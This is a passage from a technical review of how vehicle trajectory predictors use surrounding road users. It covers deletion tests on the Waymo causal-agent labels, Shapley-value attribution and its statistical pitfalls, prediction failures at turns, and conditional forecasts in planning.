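Equal-number deletion separates the two explanations better because it leaves most of the traffic in place. The models' errors still changed by 8 to 16% of their original level, which the unfamiliarity of near-empty scenes can hardly explain. The main test deletes nearly seven times as many agents as the equal-number test in an average scene, but Abs(Δ) is only 2.6 times as large. If every deleted agent changed the error by a small random amount, independently of the others, the total change would grow with the square root of the number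 deleted, so it would also be about 2.6 times as large. The match could be a coincidence, since it relies on averages over very different scenes, but it suggests that many small dependencies could produce the overall result even if near-empty scenes pose no special difficulty.

The third explanation is that models use other agents in place of the map. In one scene, deleting the non-causal agents led MultiPath++ to predict right turns in the middle of a straight road.

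The static deletions provide a rough test of this idea that the paper does not discuss. Parked cars often line the road, so removing them should increase the error of a model that uses them to infer where vehicles can drive. Average error rose slightly for Wayformer and both versions of MultiPath++, but it fell for all three Scene Transformer models, including from 0.493 to 0.462 metres for the joint one. Parked cars therefore seem to serve as a substitute map in only some architectures, if at all, and to be mostly a distraction in others.

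The last explanation is the limited number of predicted paths. MultiPath++ and Scene Transformer distribute their six paths according to the input, and a plausible manoeuvre may get none. For example, a model might normally predict four straight paths and two right turns, but six straight paths at different speeds after a deletion. If the vehicle then turns right, even the closest path belongs to the wrong manoeuvre, so a small internal change can cause a very large error.

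This explanation accounts well for the long tail, but not for why an irrelevant agent influenced the choice of paths. It therefore works best combined with one of the other explanations. In the combined account, a spurious cue shifts the model's estimate a little, and the limited set of paths turns that shift into a missing turn. The paper does not measure how much each explanation contributes.

### Problems with the labels

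In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) object that the labels leave out indirect influence. In their example, an elderly pedestrian makes a second pedestrian change course, which makes a third slow down, although the first and third never interact.

The labelling instructions exclude such chains on purpose. If the self-driving car is behind a queue of five cars, labellers needed to mark only the car directly ahead. But braking by the car at the front is a useful early sign that the self-driving car will slow down a few seconds later. Deleting the front car removes this sign and may make the forecast worse, which the test would wrongly count as reliance on an irrelevant agent.

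People also judged the agents one at a time, while the main test deletes all the non-causal ones together. Suppose two pedestrians are standing in the car's path. Removing either one would make no difference, because the other would still block the way. The instructions define an agent as non-causal if the driver would do the same with or without it, so a labeller who took this literally would mark neither pedestrian as causal. The test would then delete both, leaving the road clear. The instruction to include doubtful cases probably prevents most errors this obvious, but subtler combinations are harder to notice.

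Rahimi and colleagues studied group effects in a simulator, where they could rerun a scene without certain agents and see what really changed. They measured the effect of removing a set of agents R as the average distance between the target's path in the full scene and its path without them:

$$\mathcal E_R=\lVert y_{\text{full}}-y_{R\ \text{removed}}\rVert$$

The scenes contained 8 to 18 simulated pedestrians who avoided collisions and sometimes followed one another. The target often changed its path when more than two neighbours were deleted, even though each was non-causal on its own. If real traffic behaves similarly, the recorded path is not always the correct prediction after neighbours are deleted, and Abs(Δ) includes some changes that a good predictor should make.

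The researchers also trained six predictors on these simulated scenes and deleted one agent at a time. The predicted effect of a deletion was wrong by only 0.024 to 0.049 metres on average for non-causal agents, but by 0.33 to 0.72 metres for causal agents that influenced the target directly. The larger errors arose mostly because the models underestimated how much the target would react. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that models are already partly robust to irrelevant agents, and that their greater weakness is failing to recognise indirect influence.

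The result is a useful correction, but it does not refute the findings on real traffic. The simulator has no traffic lights, shops or parked cars, so it lacks most of the shared causes that make irrelevant agents informative. Deleting one pedestrian is also a much milder test than deleting 87% of a scene. The errors for non-causal agents are small partly because the true effect is close to zero. They amount to 8 to 18% of the models' average prediction errors, which are 0.24 to 0.33 metres. Roelofs and colleagues found changes of a similar relative size when they deleted equal numbers of agents, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

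The Waymo labels are also limited because they exist only for the self-driving car, whose cameras and lidar capture its own surroundings much better than what another driver can see. In operation, the planner decides the self-driving car's path and needs forecasts for other road users. They may be partly hidden, with shorter tracks and less visible surroundings. A predictor could rely on irrelevant traffic more or less heavily in such cases, and the benchmark cannot show which.

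### Later tests on newer models

Other groups have since used the labels to test newer predictors. Ahmadi and colleagues deleted all non-causal agents from the input of MTR, the query-based model mentioned earlier. Abs(Δ) was 21.5% of the original error when MTR predicted only the self-driving car, and 19.5% in a version trained to predict other agents as well. Both figures are slightly below the range that Roelofs and colleagues reported.

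Jost and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on MTR and on EDA, a predictor from 2023. They trained each model with five random seeds on a fifth of the Waymo data:

| Model | All non-causal agents deleted | All causal agents deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 12.7% ± 1.7 | 61.7% ± 6.3 |
| EDA | 17.0% ± 0.4 | 72.7% ± 1.5 |

Deleting causal agents affects these models four to five times as strongly as deleting irrelevant ones, whereas the two deletions affected the six older models almost equally. Newer predictors may therefore be better at telling relevant traffic from irrelevant traffic. But the two research groups got different results for MTR, about 20% in one paper and 12.7% in the other. This gap is much larger than the variation between seeds, so it probably comes from differences in how they trained and scored the model. Small differences between models in separate papers therefore mean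 little. Neither group tested the leading models of 2026, such as DONUT and Parallel ModeSeq.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (August 2026) combined deletion with a change in the type of scene in their benchmark *ControlledShifts*. They sorted about 45,000 Waymo scenes by the number of non-causal agents and set aside the most crowded 15% for testing. They trained four models, including Wayformer and MTR, on the remaining scenes, unaltered, and tested them on the crowded scenes with every non-causal agent deleted. The average minADE was 23 to 35% higher than on ordinary validation scenes. Unlike the percentages based on Abs(Δ), these figures are real losses of average accuracy.

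The deletions cause only part of the loss. Navarro and colleagues also trained a simple predictor that receives only the target's own past motion. Deleting other agents cannot affect it, yet its minADE rose by 6% and its minFDE by 12%, so motion in the crowded scenes must be harder to predict from the target's past alone. The four full models' minFDE rose by 21 to 27%, about twice as much. In metres, however, the simple predictor's endpoint error grew more, by 1.4 metres compared with 0.5 to 1.0 metres for the full models. Running the models on the same crowded scenes with all agents present would show how much of the loss comes from the deletions, but the benchmark's test set contains only the versions with agents deleted.

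## Measuring the influence of each road user

Deleting a whole group of road users does not show which of them the predictor relied on, and deleting them one at a time can mislead because two agents may provide the same information. Suppose two cars move off at a green light, and a predictor needs only one of them to forecast that the target vehicle will go. Deleting either car changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant, although deleting both would ruin the forecast. Shapley values avoid this problem by testing each agent in every combination of the others. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

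### Dividing the error among agents

Let N be the set of surrounding agents in a scene, and v(S) the prediction error when the model receives only the agents in the subset S. The Shapley value of agent i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The last bracket is the change in error when agent i joins the agents in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the agents in S come before i. The sum is agent i's average effect on the error over all orders in which agents could enter the scene. Since v is an error, a negative value means the agent improves the forecast.

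In an invented scene with two surrounding agents, A and B, the prediction error is 1.20 metres with neither agent, 1.00 with A alone, 1.30 with B alone and 1.05 with both.

| Order of entry | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.00 − 1.20 = −0.20 | 1.05 − 1.00 = +0.05 |
| B, then A | 1.05 − 1.30 = −0.25 | 1.30 − 1.20 = +0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.225 | +0.075 |

A lowers the error by 22.5 centimetres and B raises it by 7.5. Together they account for exactly the 15-centimetre difference in error between the empty scene and the full one. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) lists this exact accounting among the defining properties of Shapley values. Another is that an agent gets a value of zero if it never changes the error, whichever others are present. Agents with identical effects get identical values,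 so the two cars at the green light would share the credit equally.

The number of combinations doubles with every agent, so a scene with 24 agents has almost 17 million. In practice, researchers sample random orders of the agents. For each order, they run the model with no surrounding agents, then add the agents one by one and run it again after each addition. For 24 agents, this takes 25 runs and gives one estimate of each agent's effect. The average over many random orders is unbiased, but as Mitchell and colleagues note, its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

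### The insertion test

Shapley values can also be used to rank agents for an insertion test, which starts with no surrounding agents, adds them in order from most helpful to most harmful, and plots the error after each step. In the example, the error starts at 1.20 metres, falls to 1.00 when A is added and rises to 1.05 when B is added. *RISE* (2018) introduced the test for image classifiers, adding pixels instead of agents to check whether the highest-ranked pixels mattered most.

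*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) extends the test to models that predict numbers. It shows that sorting by Shapley value does not always give the best order, because inputs can interact. Some subset of agents may therefore give a lower error than the lowest point of the curve. The paper also cites the objection that partly deleted inputs are unlike anything in the training data, which applies equally to an intersection with most of its traffic missing.

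Jost and colleagues ran the insertion test on trajectory predictors and got a U-shaped curve. This shape follows largely from the sorting. If the agents' effects are additive, the error must fall as helpful agents are added and rise once harmful ones are, even if all the effects are random. The depth of the U is more informative, but it needs a baseline, as explained below.

### Early models made little use of neighbours

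Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, were the first to apply Shapley values to trajectory prediction. They tested three published models (Social-STGCNN, Trajectron++ and PECNet) and Trajectron++Edge, their own variant with a separate connection to each neighbour. They used recordings from nuScenes, two datasets of mostly pedestrians, and SportVU, which tracks the players and the ball in professional basketball games.

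To summarise the neighbours' influence, the researchers took the value of the most helpful neighbour in each scene and averaged it over all scenes. They called this average the social interaction score. On nuScenes and the pedestrian data, the score was close to zero, while the target's own past motion contributed by far the most. They then added a random agent from another time or scene, and it scored almost the same as the real neighbours.

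On basketball data, the same kinds of models did use the other players. The table gives minADE in each dataset's own units, so values can only be compared within a column.

| Model | nuScenes, with neighbours | nuScenes, without | SportVU, with neighbours | SportVU, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.49 | 0.49 | 4.86 | 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | 0.26 | 0.26 | 4.78 | 7.49 |
| PECNet | – | – | 7.95 | 9.78 |

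Removing the other players raised the prediction error by 23 to 57%, and real players had clearly higher influence scores than random ones. The models could evidently learn interactions, but doing so would have done little to reduce their error on the driving and pedestrian recordings.

The near-zero score is fairly strong evidence because picking the most helpful of several neighbours raises the score even if their effects are just noise. But the score is an average, and Makansi and colleagues point out that interactions are rare and brief, so a model might use a neighbour well in one scene out of a hundred and barely change the score. The dominance of the target's past is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers measured it against a target that had been standing still, and almost any predictor will fail badly if a moving car's history shows it parked.

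They also discuss when a helpful value indicates a real cause. One condition is that no unobserved factor influences both the agent and the target. This condition often fails in traffic, as in the earlier example of the hidden traffic light.

### Helpful and harmful neighbours in newer models

Jost and colleagues repeated the analysis in April 2026 on five newer predictors. They trained QEANet and LAformer on nuScenes, and MTR and EDA on a fifth of the Waymo data, using five random seeds for each model. They trained BeTop, which predicts two interacting agents jointly, on the full Waymo data using three seeds.

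Each surrounding agent's Shapley value measures its effect on the NLL, which takes the predicted probabilities into account. Agents that lower the NLL are called "Super Agents", and those that raise it, making the forecast worse, are called "Confounding Agents". The second name is unfortunate because these agents need not be confounders in the causal sense.

The researchers then ran each model with all surrounding agents, with only the helpful ones, and with none. Errors in the table are minADE in metres, with ten predicted paths for the nuScenes models. The last column shows the percentage of the improvement from helpful agents that is lost when the others are present. For QEANet, helpful agents alone lower the error by 0.155 metres, and adding the rest raises it by 0.092 metres, which cancels 59% of the improvement.

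| Model | All agents | Only helpful agents | No agents | Improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet (nuScenes) | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 | 59% |
| LAformer (nuScenes) | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 | 46% |
| MTR (Waymo) | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 | 3% |
| EDA (Waymo) | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 | 3% |
| BeTop (Waymo, joint) | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 | 25% |

Jost and colleagues conclude that the helpful and harmful contributions of surrounding agents nearly cancel out, leaving only a marginal benefit. This fits the nuScenes models much better than the others. MTR's error rises by 28% without surrounding agents, which is more than a marginal effect. Removing only the harmful agents lowers its error by half a centimetre, well within the 2.6-centimetre variation between seeds.

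Even on nuScenes, the result depends on the metric. Measured by NLL, the harmful agents undo 67% of the improvement for QEANet and 75% for LAformer, so "nearly cancel" is a reasonable description, though somewhat overstated. But for LAformer's minADE, the share undone falls to 12% when the metric is computed over five predicted paths instead of ten.

The choice of score may also make MTR look better than it is. The paper reports no NLL for MTR in the three conditions, and minADE ignores the predicted probabilities, which harmful agents could degrade more than the trajectories themselves. To save computing time, the researchers also restricted the Shapley analysis of MTR and EDA to scenes with at most 24 agents. Many Waymo scenes have more agents than that, and so more irrelevant traffic that could mislead the models.

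The errors without surrounding agents probably overstate how much those agents help prediction, because the researchers trained every model with surrounding agents and then removed them for the test. A model trained without them would be a better baseline. Ettinger and colleagues did train separate networks, and modelling interactions lowered the vehicle error by only 12% when the network also had the map. For MTR, including the surrounding agents lowers the error by 22%. The two models are too different for a close comparison, but part of MTR's larger reduction may come from testing it on empty scenes unlike its training data.

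### Choosing agents after seeing the outcome

The main weakness of the analysis is that it uses the true path both to decide which agents are helpful and to measure the improvement, so some improvement is bound to appear. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this error circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to select cases and then to test them. Jost and colleagues state that their selection is retrospective and needs the true outcome, but they don't estimate how much of the improvement it creates.

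Even a perfect predictor would appear to have harmful agents. Suppose that when the car in the next lane brakes, the target stops in 80% of scenes, and that a predictor unable to see that car would put the chance at 50%. A perfect predictor that sees the car says 80%. Its loss, calculated as in the parked-car example, is as follows:

| What the target does | Share of scenes | Without the car | With the car | With the car only when it helps |
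|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 80% | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Drives on | 20% | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Average | | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

In one scene out of five, the car's presence makes the forecast worse, so the car would count as a Confounding Agent. Dropping it in just those scenes seems to improve a perfect predictor from 0.50 to 0.32. No real predictor could do this, because choosing when to drop the car requires knowing in advance whether the target will stop. Jost and colleagues say the gap between predicting with all agents and with only the helpful ones should ideally approach zero, but in this example the gap is large even for a perfect predictor.

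Random influences also produce a gap. Suppose ten surrounding agents each shift the error by a normally distributed random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. If the effects add up, the ten together leave the average error unchanged, but keeping only the agents that happened to lower it gives an apparent improvement of about 8 centimetres on average. The measured gaps are 9.2 centimetres for QEANet and 6.6 centimetres for LAformer. Small random influences could therefore produce gaps of this size, but the similarity is weak evidence that they did, because the 2 centimetres is an invented figure. The researchers also chose agents by NLL and measured the gap in minADE, which should inflate it less than using the same metric for both, as this example does.

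A fair control would apply the same procedure to agents that cannot have influenced the road user being predicted. Makansi and colleagues' random agents could serve this purpose with few changes. Researchers could replace each scene's surrounding agents with the same number from other recordings, matched for distance and speed and placed on real lanes. They would then calculate Shapley values, keep only the agents that seem to help, and measure how much the prediction improves. Only the amount by which the original gap exceeds this improvement would be evidence that the model responds to real neighbours in a systematically harmful way.

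Testing whether a better model could close the gap requires a selection rule that doesn't use the test outcome. The filter of Ahmadi and colleagues, described earlier, uses such a rule, and it made minADE slightly worse.

The selection is biased in one direction, towards finding harmful agents, yet removing those agents improved minADE by less than 1% for MTR and EDA. This makes the results for these two models more convincing than the others.

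### Disagreement between training runs

The seed experiment offers another way to separate lasting influences from chance. For each surrounding agent i, Jost and colleagues calculated the share of M trained versions of a model in which the agent was helpful:

$$r_i=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb 1\left[\phi_{i,j}<0\right]$$

With five versions, a value of 1 means that the agent was helpful for all of them, and 0 means that it was helpful for none. If each version's result were an independent toss of a fair coin, all five would agree on only one agent in sixteen.

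The five versions of QEANet followed the random baseline closely. The researchers also ran a single trained version five times with different random numbers at prediction time, and most agents stayed either helpful or harmful across all five runs. This second test helps separate real differences between trained models from noise in the attribution method, which *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out studies often fail to do. Most of the disagreement here seems to come from training.

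Jost and colleagues conclude that the versions learn different ways of making decisions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which studies models of similar accuracy, warns that low agreement between attributions is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms. Attributions may also disagree because inputs are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, argues that when two inputs carry the same information, retraining can reverse their ranking up to half the time. For example, one version of QEANet might infer a green light from the car on the left and another from the car on the right, though both learned the same rule. But the preprint's proofs concern an input's importance across a whole dataset, not its effect in a single scene.

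Counting signs also gives every agent equal weight. An agent that lowers the NLL by a thousandth counts as helpful, just like one that prevents a missed turn. If most agents in a scene have almost no effect, their signs will be close to random even when all five versions agree on the few that matter. Comparing the sizes of the values, or comparing only the agents with large values, would test this.

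In a stricter test, researchers could choose the helpful agents with one version and measure the improvement on another. Most of QEANet's gap would probably vanish, since the versions barely agree on which agents help. Some could remain by luck, because both versions are scored against the same outcome. For example, if the target drives on when four in five drivers would stop, the braking car makes every version's prediction worse.

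### A weak match with human labels

For MTR, Jost and colleagues compared the Shapley values with the human causal labels. Causal agents were only slightly more likely than chance to be helpful, and many made the forecast worse. The values of non-causal agents followed the random baseline. The researchers take this as confirmation that the model does not prioritise the agents that matter.

The same study's deletion test, described earlier, seems to show the opposite, because removing causal agents changed MTR's error much more. The two results are compatible because the deletion test measures the size of a change, while the comparison with the labels accounts for its direction. MTR can respond strongly to a car that matters and still respond wrongly, for example by predicting that the target will yield when the target actually goes first. MTR gives relevant traffic more weight, but this often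 fails to improve the forecast.

Some mismatch would remain even with a perfect model. As in the braking example, a relevant agent is sometimes evidence for the likelier outcome, but the less likely one happens. Roelofs and colleagues likewise found that deleting causal agents improved minADE in a significant fraction of scenes. The labels also include some agents that mattered only outside the prediction window.

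The average sizes of the values are more worrying than the counts. The mean value was about −0.5 in NLL for causal agents that helped all five versions of MTR, but above 4 for non-causal agents that harmed all five. Randomness in training is unlikely to cause a large error in all five independently trained versions, although an unusual outcome could. A few extreme scenes may also dominate these means. Still, the means suggest that irrelevant traffic can badly distort MTR's probabilities while hardly changing its closest path. That would explain why removing harmful agents improved its minADE so little.

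### Reconciling the two studies

The studies agree that surrounding agents contribute little overall on nuScenes. Removing them left the minADE of both Trajectron++ models unchanged and raised it by only 6% for QEANet and 8% for LAformer. On the Waymo data, which Ettinger and colleagues selected for close interactions, removal raised the error by 24 to 28%, and the effect was similar or larger on basketball data. How much a model uses surrounding agents seems to depend heavily on how often they are needed to predict the motion in its training recordings.

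The two studies disagree on why neighbouring road users contribute little overall. Makansi and colleagues found that the models' predictions did not depend on neighbours, while Jost and colleagues found that some neighbours improved predictions considerably and others worsened them considerably. Cancellation cannot explain the result from Makansi and colleagues, because the social interaction score uses only the most helpful neighbour in each scene. If helpful and harmful neighbours had been offsetting each other, the score would have been well above zero.

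Neither group ran the other's models, so the models may account for the difference. Trajectron++ merges all neighbours of the same type before relating them to the target, which makes it hard to single out one car. However, Trajectron++Edge keeps them separate and did no better on nuScenes. The tasks probably differed too, since the older study's nuScenes errors of 0.26 to 0.49 metres are far below QEANet's 1.05 metres.

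*Recall to Predict* (2026) reports that a model trained on Waymo data gives about 42% of its attention to neighbouring agents and less than 8% to the target's own history. This need not contradict the older study. The 42% is divided among many neighbours, while the attention to the target falls almost entirely on its last four time steps, which are enough to give its speed and heading. The target's history could therefore supply most of the accuracy despite its small share of attention, but testing this would require removing each input and measuring the error.

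## Wrong predictions at intersections and turns

Reliance on irrelevant road users matters most at intersections, where the target's track and the map are not enough to predict its next manoeuvre. A spurious cue can then determine whether the forecast includes a turn. On a road without exits, a predictor that has learned the same cue will probably still forecast that a car follows its lane.

### Similar pasts, different futures

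Suppose two cars approach an intersection at 40 km/h in a lane that allows both straight travel and right turns. Until the car that will turn brakes or steers, their tracks are nearly identical, and the predictor has little other information to distinguish them. Waymo's public data do not include indicator lights. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) uses a much larger in-house dataset that includes whether a vehicle is signalling, but drivers do not always signal.

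This uncertainty makes spurious cues more valuable in training. As explained earlier, adding an irrelevant agent A to the rest of the input X lowers the best achievable loss by the mutual information I(Y; A | X). That reduction cannot exceed the uncertainty that X leaves:

$$I(Y;A\mid X)\le H(Y\mid X)$$

If 99% of cars stay in their lane on an open stretch of road, the uncertainty about the manoeuvre is 0.056, measured in the same units as the training loss. If 30% of cars turn right at an intersection, the uncertainty is 0.611. A spurious cue can therefore lower the loss by up to eleven times as much at the intersection as on the open road.

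Turns are also rarer than straight travel in the training data. *UniTraj* (2024), a framework that runs several predictors on several datasets in one format, classified 54 to 68% of the paths in Waymo, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes as straight. Waymo's data had about twice as many turns as the other two. The counts depend on how a turn is defined. Gadzhiev and Morochko's *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026) required a change of direction of more than 45 degrees and found turns in 13% of Argoverse 2 test scenes. *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2020) used a threshold of 10 degrees and counted 24% of nuScenes validation cases as turns.

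Most vehicles travel straight even at intersections. *PRISA* (2026), which predicts paths from roadside lidar, reports that constant-velocity extrapolation over 2.4 seconds was competitive on average at its sites but much worse for turning vehicles, which the paper identifies as the main source of conflicts. A good average score at intersections can therefore come mostly from vehicles that did not turn.

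### How six paths can leave out a turn

As noted earlier, the limit of six paths can turn a small shift in probability into a missing turn. A rough calculation shows how rare the turn has to be. Suppose a car approaches an intersection at 10 metres per second and may stop or drive on, so that after eight seconds it is equally likely to be anywhere along 80 metres of its lane. (All numbers here are invented.) With six evenly spaced straight paths, the closest predicted endpoint is 3.3 metres from the true one on average, and with five it is 4.0 metres. The sixth straight path thus saves 0.67 metres when the car goes straight. If the model uses that path for a right turn instead, the endpoint error for turning cars falls from, say, 15 metres to 3. With p as the share of cars that turn, the right-turn path lowers the average error only if

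$$12p>0.67\,(1-p)$$

which requires p to be above about 5%.

Winner-take-all training pushes the paths towards roughly this arrangement. In the parked-car example, the model gave a right turn a 4.5% chance when the cross street was empty. This is just below the threshold, so the turn could disappear from the output.

A training loss that rewards varied predictions can make a model predict turns it would otherwise miss. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) shows an Argoverse 2 scene in which such a loss added a left turn that Wayformer had not predicted. But a turn added because the loss rewards variety is not evidence that the model has learned when cars turn left.

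A model may also predict the correct turn but rank it too low. *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* reports results for turning cars alone for the model from *MultiPath* (2019), the predecessor of MultiPath++. On nuScenes, the model's top-ranked path had an average error of 4.60 metres, compared with 1.98 metres for the closest of its ten paths.

### Turn failures in the deletion test

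Roelofs and colleagues published pictures of several scenes in which deleting all non-causal agents changed the forecast drastically.

In one scene the self-driving car turned right. Scene Transformer predicted the turn when all road users were present, but missed it after the deletion. In another scene, the marginal version of the model also no longer predicted the correct manoeuvre at all. The deleted traffic evidently helped the model predict these manoeuvres, perhaps in the same way as the parked cars in the invented example, or perhaps because moving cars showed which directions the lane allowed.

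MultiPath++ may also have used irrelevant traffic when it predicted the right turns mentioned earlier, in the middle of a straight road. It may have inferred the edge of the road from cars along the kerb or in neighbouring lanes.

In a third picture, the self-driving car went straight ahead, but the marginal Scene Transformer did not predict this when all agents were present. Roelofs and colleagues suspect a spurious correlation with a non-causal agent in front of the car. After that agent and the others were deleted, the forecast included the correct path, but one of the predicted right turns became much too wide for a human driver. The deleted agents included stationary cross traffic, which may have helped the model infer where the drivable area ended. If both explanations are right, the model's use of irrelevant agents both hurt and helped its predictions in this scene.

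None of the pictures show which agents served as the cue for the turn, because the test deleted all the non-causal agents at once. Researchers could restore the agents in random orders, as they do to compute Shapley values, and record which ones make the model predict the turn again. That would also show whether the prediction depended on one parked car or a whole row of them.

Roelofs and colleagues chose the pictures from the scenes with the largest changes, so the pictures do not show how often such failures happen. The closest measure of that is the miss rate, which rose after the deletions from 5.9% to 6.4% for the Scene Transformer trained only on the self-driving car, from 5.9% to 6.3% for Wayformer, and from 14.2% to 15.7% for MultiPath++ trained on all agents. It fell slightly for the joint Scene Transformer. These are net changes, and many misses are errors in speed rather than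 direction.

### Errors by manoeuvre

*UniTraj* breaks down MTR's errors on nuScenes by what the target actually did. The score in the table is minFDE plus a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the closest path. The penalty is at most 1, so most of each figure is endpoint error in metres.

| Manoeuvre | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo |
|---|---|---|
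| Stationary | 2.15 | 2.23 |
| Straight | 2.58 | 2.31 |
| Straight, veering left | 4.26 | 3.06 |
| Straight, veering right | 4.85 | 3.13 |
| Left turn | 4.85 | 2.82 |
| Right turn | 4.82 | 3.53 |
| Left U-turn | 5.17 | 2.10 |
| Right U-turn | 8.13 | 2.98 |
| All | 2.86 | 2.27 |

When trained on nuScenes alone, MTR had almost twice as much error on left and right turns as on straight paths. The overall error of 2.86 mostly reflects straight driving, because most cars go straight. Training on all three datasets, with about 63 times as many paths, cut the error by 42% for left turns and 27% for right turns, but by only 10% for straight paths. A shortage of recorded turns therefore seems to explain much of the gap, though the error on right turns was still 53% higher than on straight paths. The U-turn figures come from very few cases. MTR dates from 2022, so the table does not show how well the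 leading models of 2026 handle turns.

More recently, Gadzhiev and Morochko trained a much simpler model, a small recurrent network, on Argoverse 2. It predicts a single path over six seconds from the target's own track, without a map or information about neighbouring agents. On turns, its error was 24 to 27% lower than that of constant-velocity or constant-acceleration extrapolation, whichever was better. The track evidently contains some signs of an upcoming turn, such as braking. But with the history reduced to one position per second, the published figures imply an average error of about 6.7 metres on turns, compared with 3.75 metres over all agents.

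Other studies also find that turns are harder to predict. *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (2023) attributes the errors on right turns to the sharp curve and to speed, since traffic lights hold back right-turning vehicles less than others. *SAIL* (2026) shows failures on sharp turns in nuScenes, where the future path departs from the past heading. It also shows comparison models reacting late to hard braking, so their predicted paths run past the true stopping point. At an intersection, that error could put a stopping car's predicted position beyond the stop line.

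Networks that plan a car's own path also have trouble with turns. *DriveSuprim* (2025) rotates training scenes to make turns more common, and its improvements were larger on turns of more than 30 degrees than on nearly straight driving. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released end-to-end models and its own model in closed-loop simulators built from real recordings. In one simulator, four of the seven models completed 33 to 56% of turns, but 87 to 91% of equally long stretches of straight road.

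Very few of these failures involved other traffic. For the released models, only about one failed turn in ten ended in a collision with another vehicle that was the model's fault. More often, the car left the road. Rotating the car by four degrees as it entered the junction made three of the models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had completed without the rotation, but only when the rotation was towards one particular side. Correcting the heading of the planned path allowed the car to complete about half of the failed turns that the researchers tested.

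Errors accumulate in models that steer, but the result still suggests that a wrong turn may not come from a spurious cue, since the model may simply be bad at turns. The deletion test gives better evidence of whether a spurious cue is to blame because it changes only the irrelevant traffic.

### Inferring the traffic light from other cars

Predictors can use cars in neighbouring lanes as a proxy for the traffic light, as described earlier, but there is little direct evidence that they do. The clearest case is a single scene from Tolstaya and colleagues, whose method flagged two vehicles in parallel lanes as interacting when both were slowing for a changing light. They acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish correlation from causation.

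The model's input included traffic-light information, but the model predicted one car's path from the other car's future path, which can reveal a light change that has not happened yet. Better detection of the current light would not solve this problem.

An ordinary predictor receives no future paths, so measuring how much it relies on neighbouring cars to infer the state of the light requires a different test. Researchers could switch the light in the input from green to red and leave every track unchanged, then restore the green light and make the neighbouring cars brake instead. If the forecast responded mainly to the neighbours even when the light was clearly visible, the model would be using them as a substitute for the light.

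Displacement errors are a poor way to find predicted red-light violations, because a path that runs the light may end close to one that stops just before it. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) therefore adds a count of red-light violations by the predicted vehicles. Its experiments do not allow right turns on red, so the count would need adjusting for the many intersections that do.

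### Predictions that depend on the car's own plan

Planning often requires predicting how another driver would respond to a particular action by the self-driving car. An ordinary predictor averages over everything the self-driving car might do, which can make the car too cautious. In conditional behaviour prediction, the model also receives a planned path for one car, called the query, and forecasts what another car will do given that path.

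Tolstaya and colleagues trained such a model on 19 million driving scenes. The model received the query car's actual path in 95% of the training samples and no path in the rest, so it learned to forecast with and without that information. Providing the path lowered the probability-weighted error over six predicted paths from 3.49 to 3.14 metres, or 10%. It lowered minADE by only 3%, which suggests that the extra information mostly improved the probabilities assigned to the predicted paths. In one scene with a turn, the ordinary forecast gave a high probability to the target crossing the intersection, while the conditional forecast showed it yielding to the query car.

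The researchers also used the model to score how strongly two cars interact. If S^A and S^B are the cars' future paths, the score is

$$I(S^A;S^B)=\mathbb E_{s^A}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p(S^B\mid s^A)\,\middle\|\,p(S^B)\right)\right]$$

The term in brackets, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the forecast for B changes once A's path is known. The score is the average of this divergence over A's possible paths. The score is symmetric, so it is the same whether A makes B brake or B makes A brake. It can also be high when a traffic light stops both cars, which is why it picked out the two cars in parallel lanes.

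### Forcing a left turn

This ambiguity becomes dangerous when a planner uses a conditional forecast to choose an action. Consider an unprotected left turn with one oncoming car. (A later section covers a left-turn crash involving a Cruise robotaxi.) Suppose oncoming drivers intend to yield 20% of the time. Human drivers who want to turn left go in 90% of those cases and in 5% of the others. In 1,000 recorded encounters, the invented counts would be:

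| Oncoming driver | Turning driver goes | Turning driver waits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to yield | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Does not intend to yield | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| All | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The turning driver goes in 220 encounters, and the oncoming driver intended to yield in 180 of them, or 82%. A conditional predictor that learns from these recordings will therefore tell the planner that a left turn comes with an 82% chance of yielding. But human drivers turned because they saw the other car slow down, or the driver wave. If the self-driving car turns regardless of such signs, it meets the same mix of drivers as everyone else, and only 20% of them intend to yield. With J for the intention, and assuming that nothing can change it, the backdoor formula from earlier gives

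$$P(\text{yield}\mid do(\text{turn}))=\sum_{j}P(\text{yield}\mid \text{turn},J=j)\,P(J=j)=1\times0.2+0\times0.8=0.2$$

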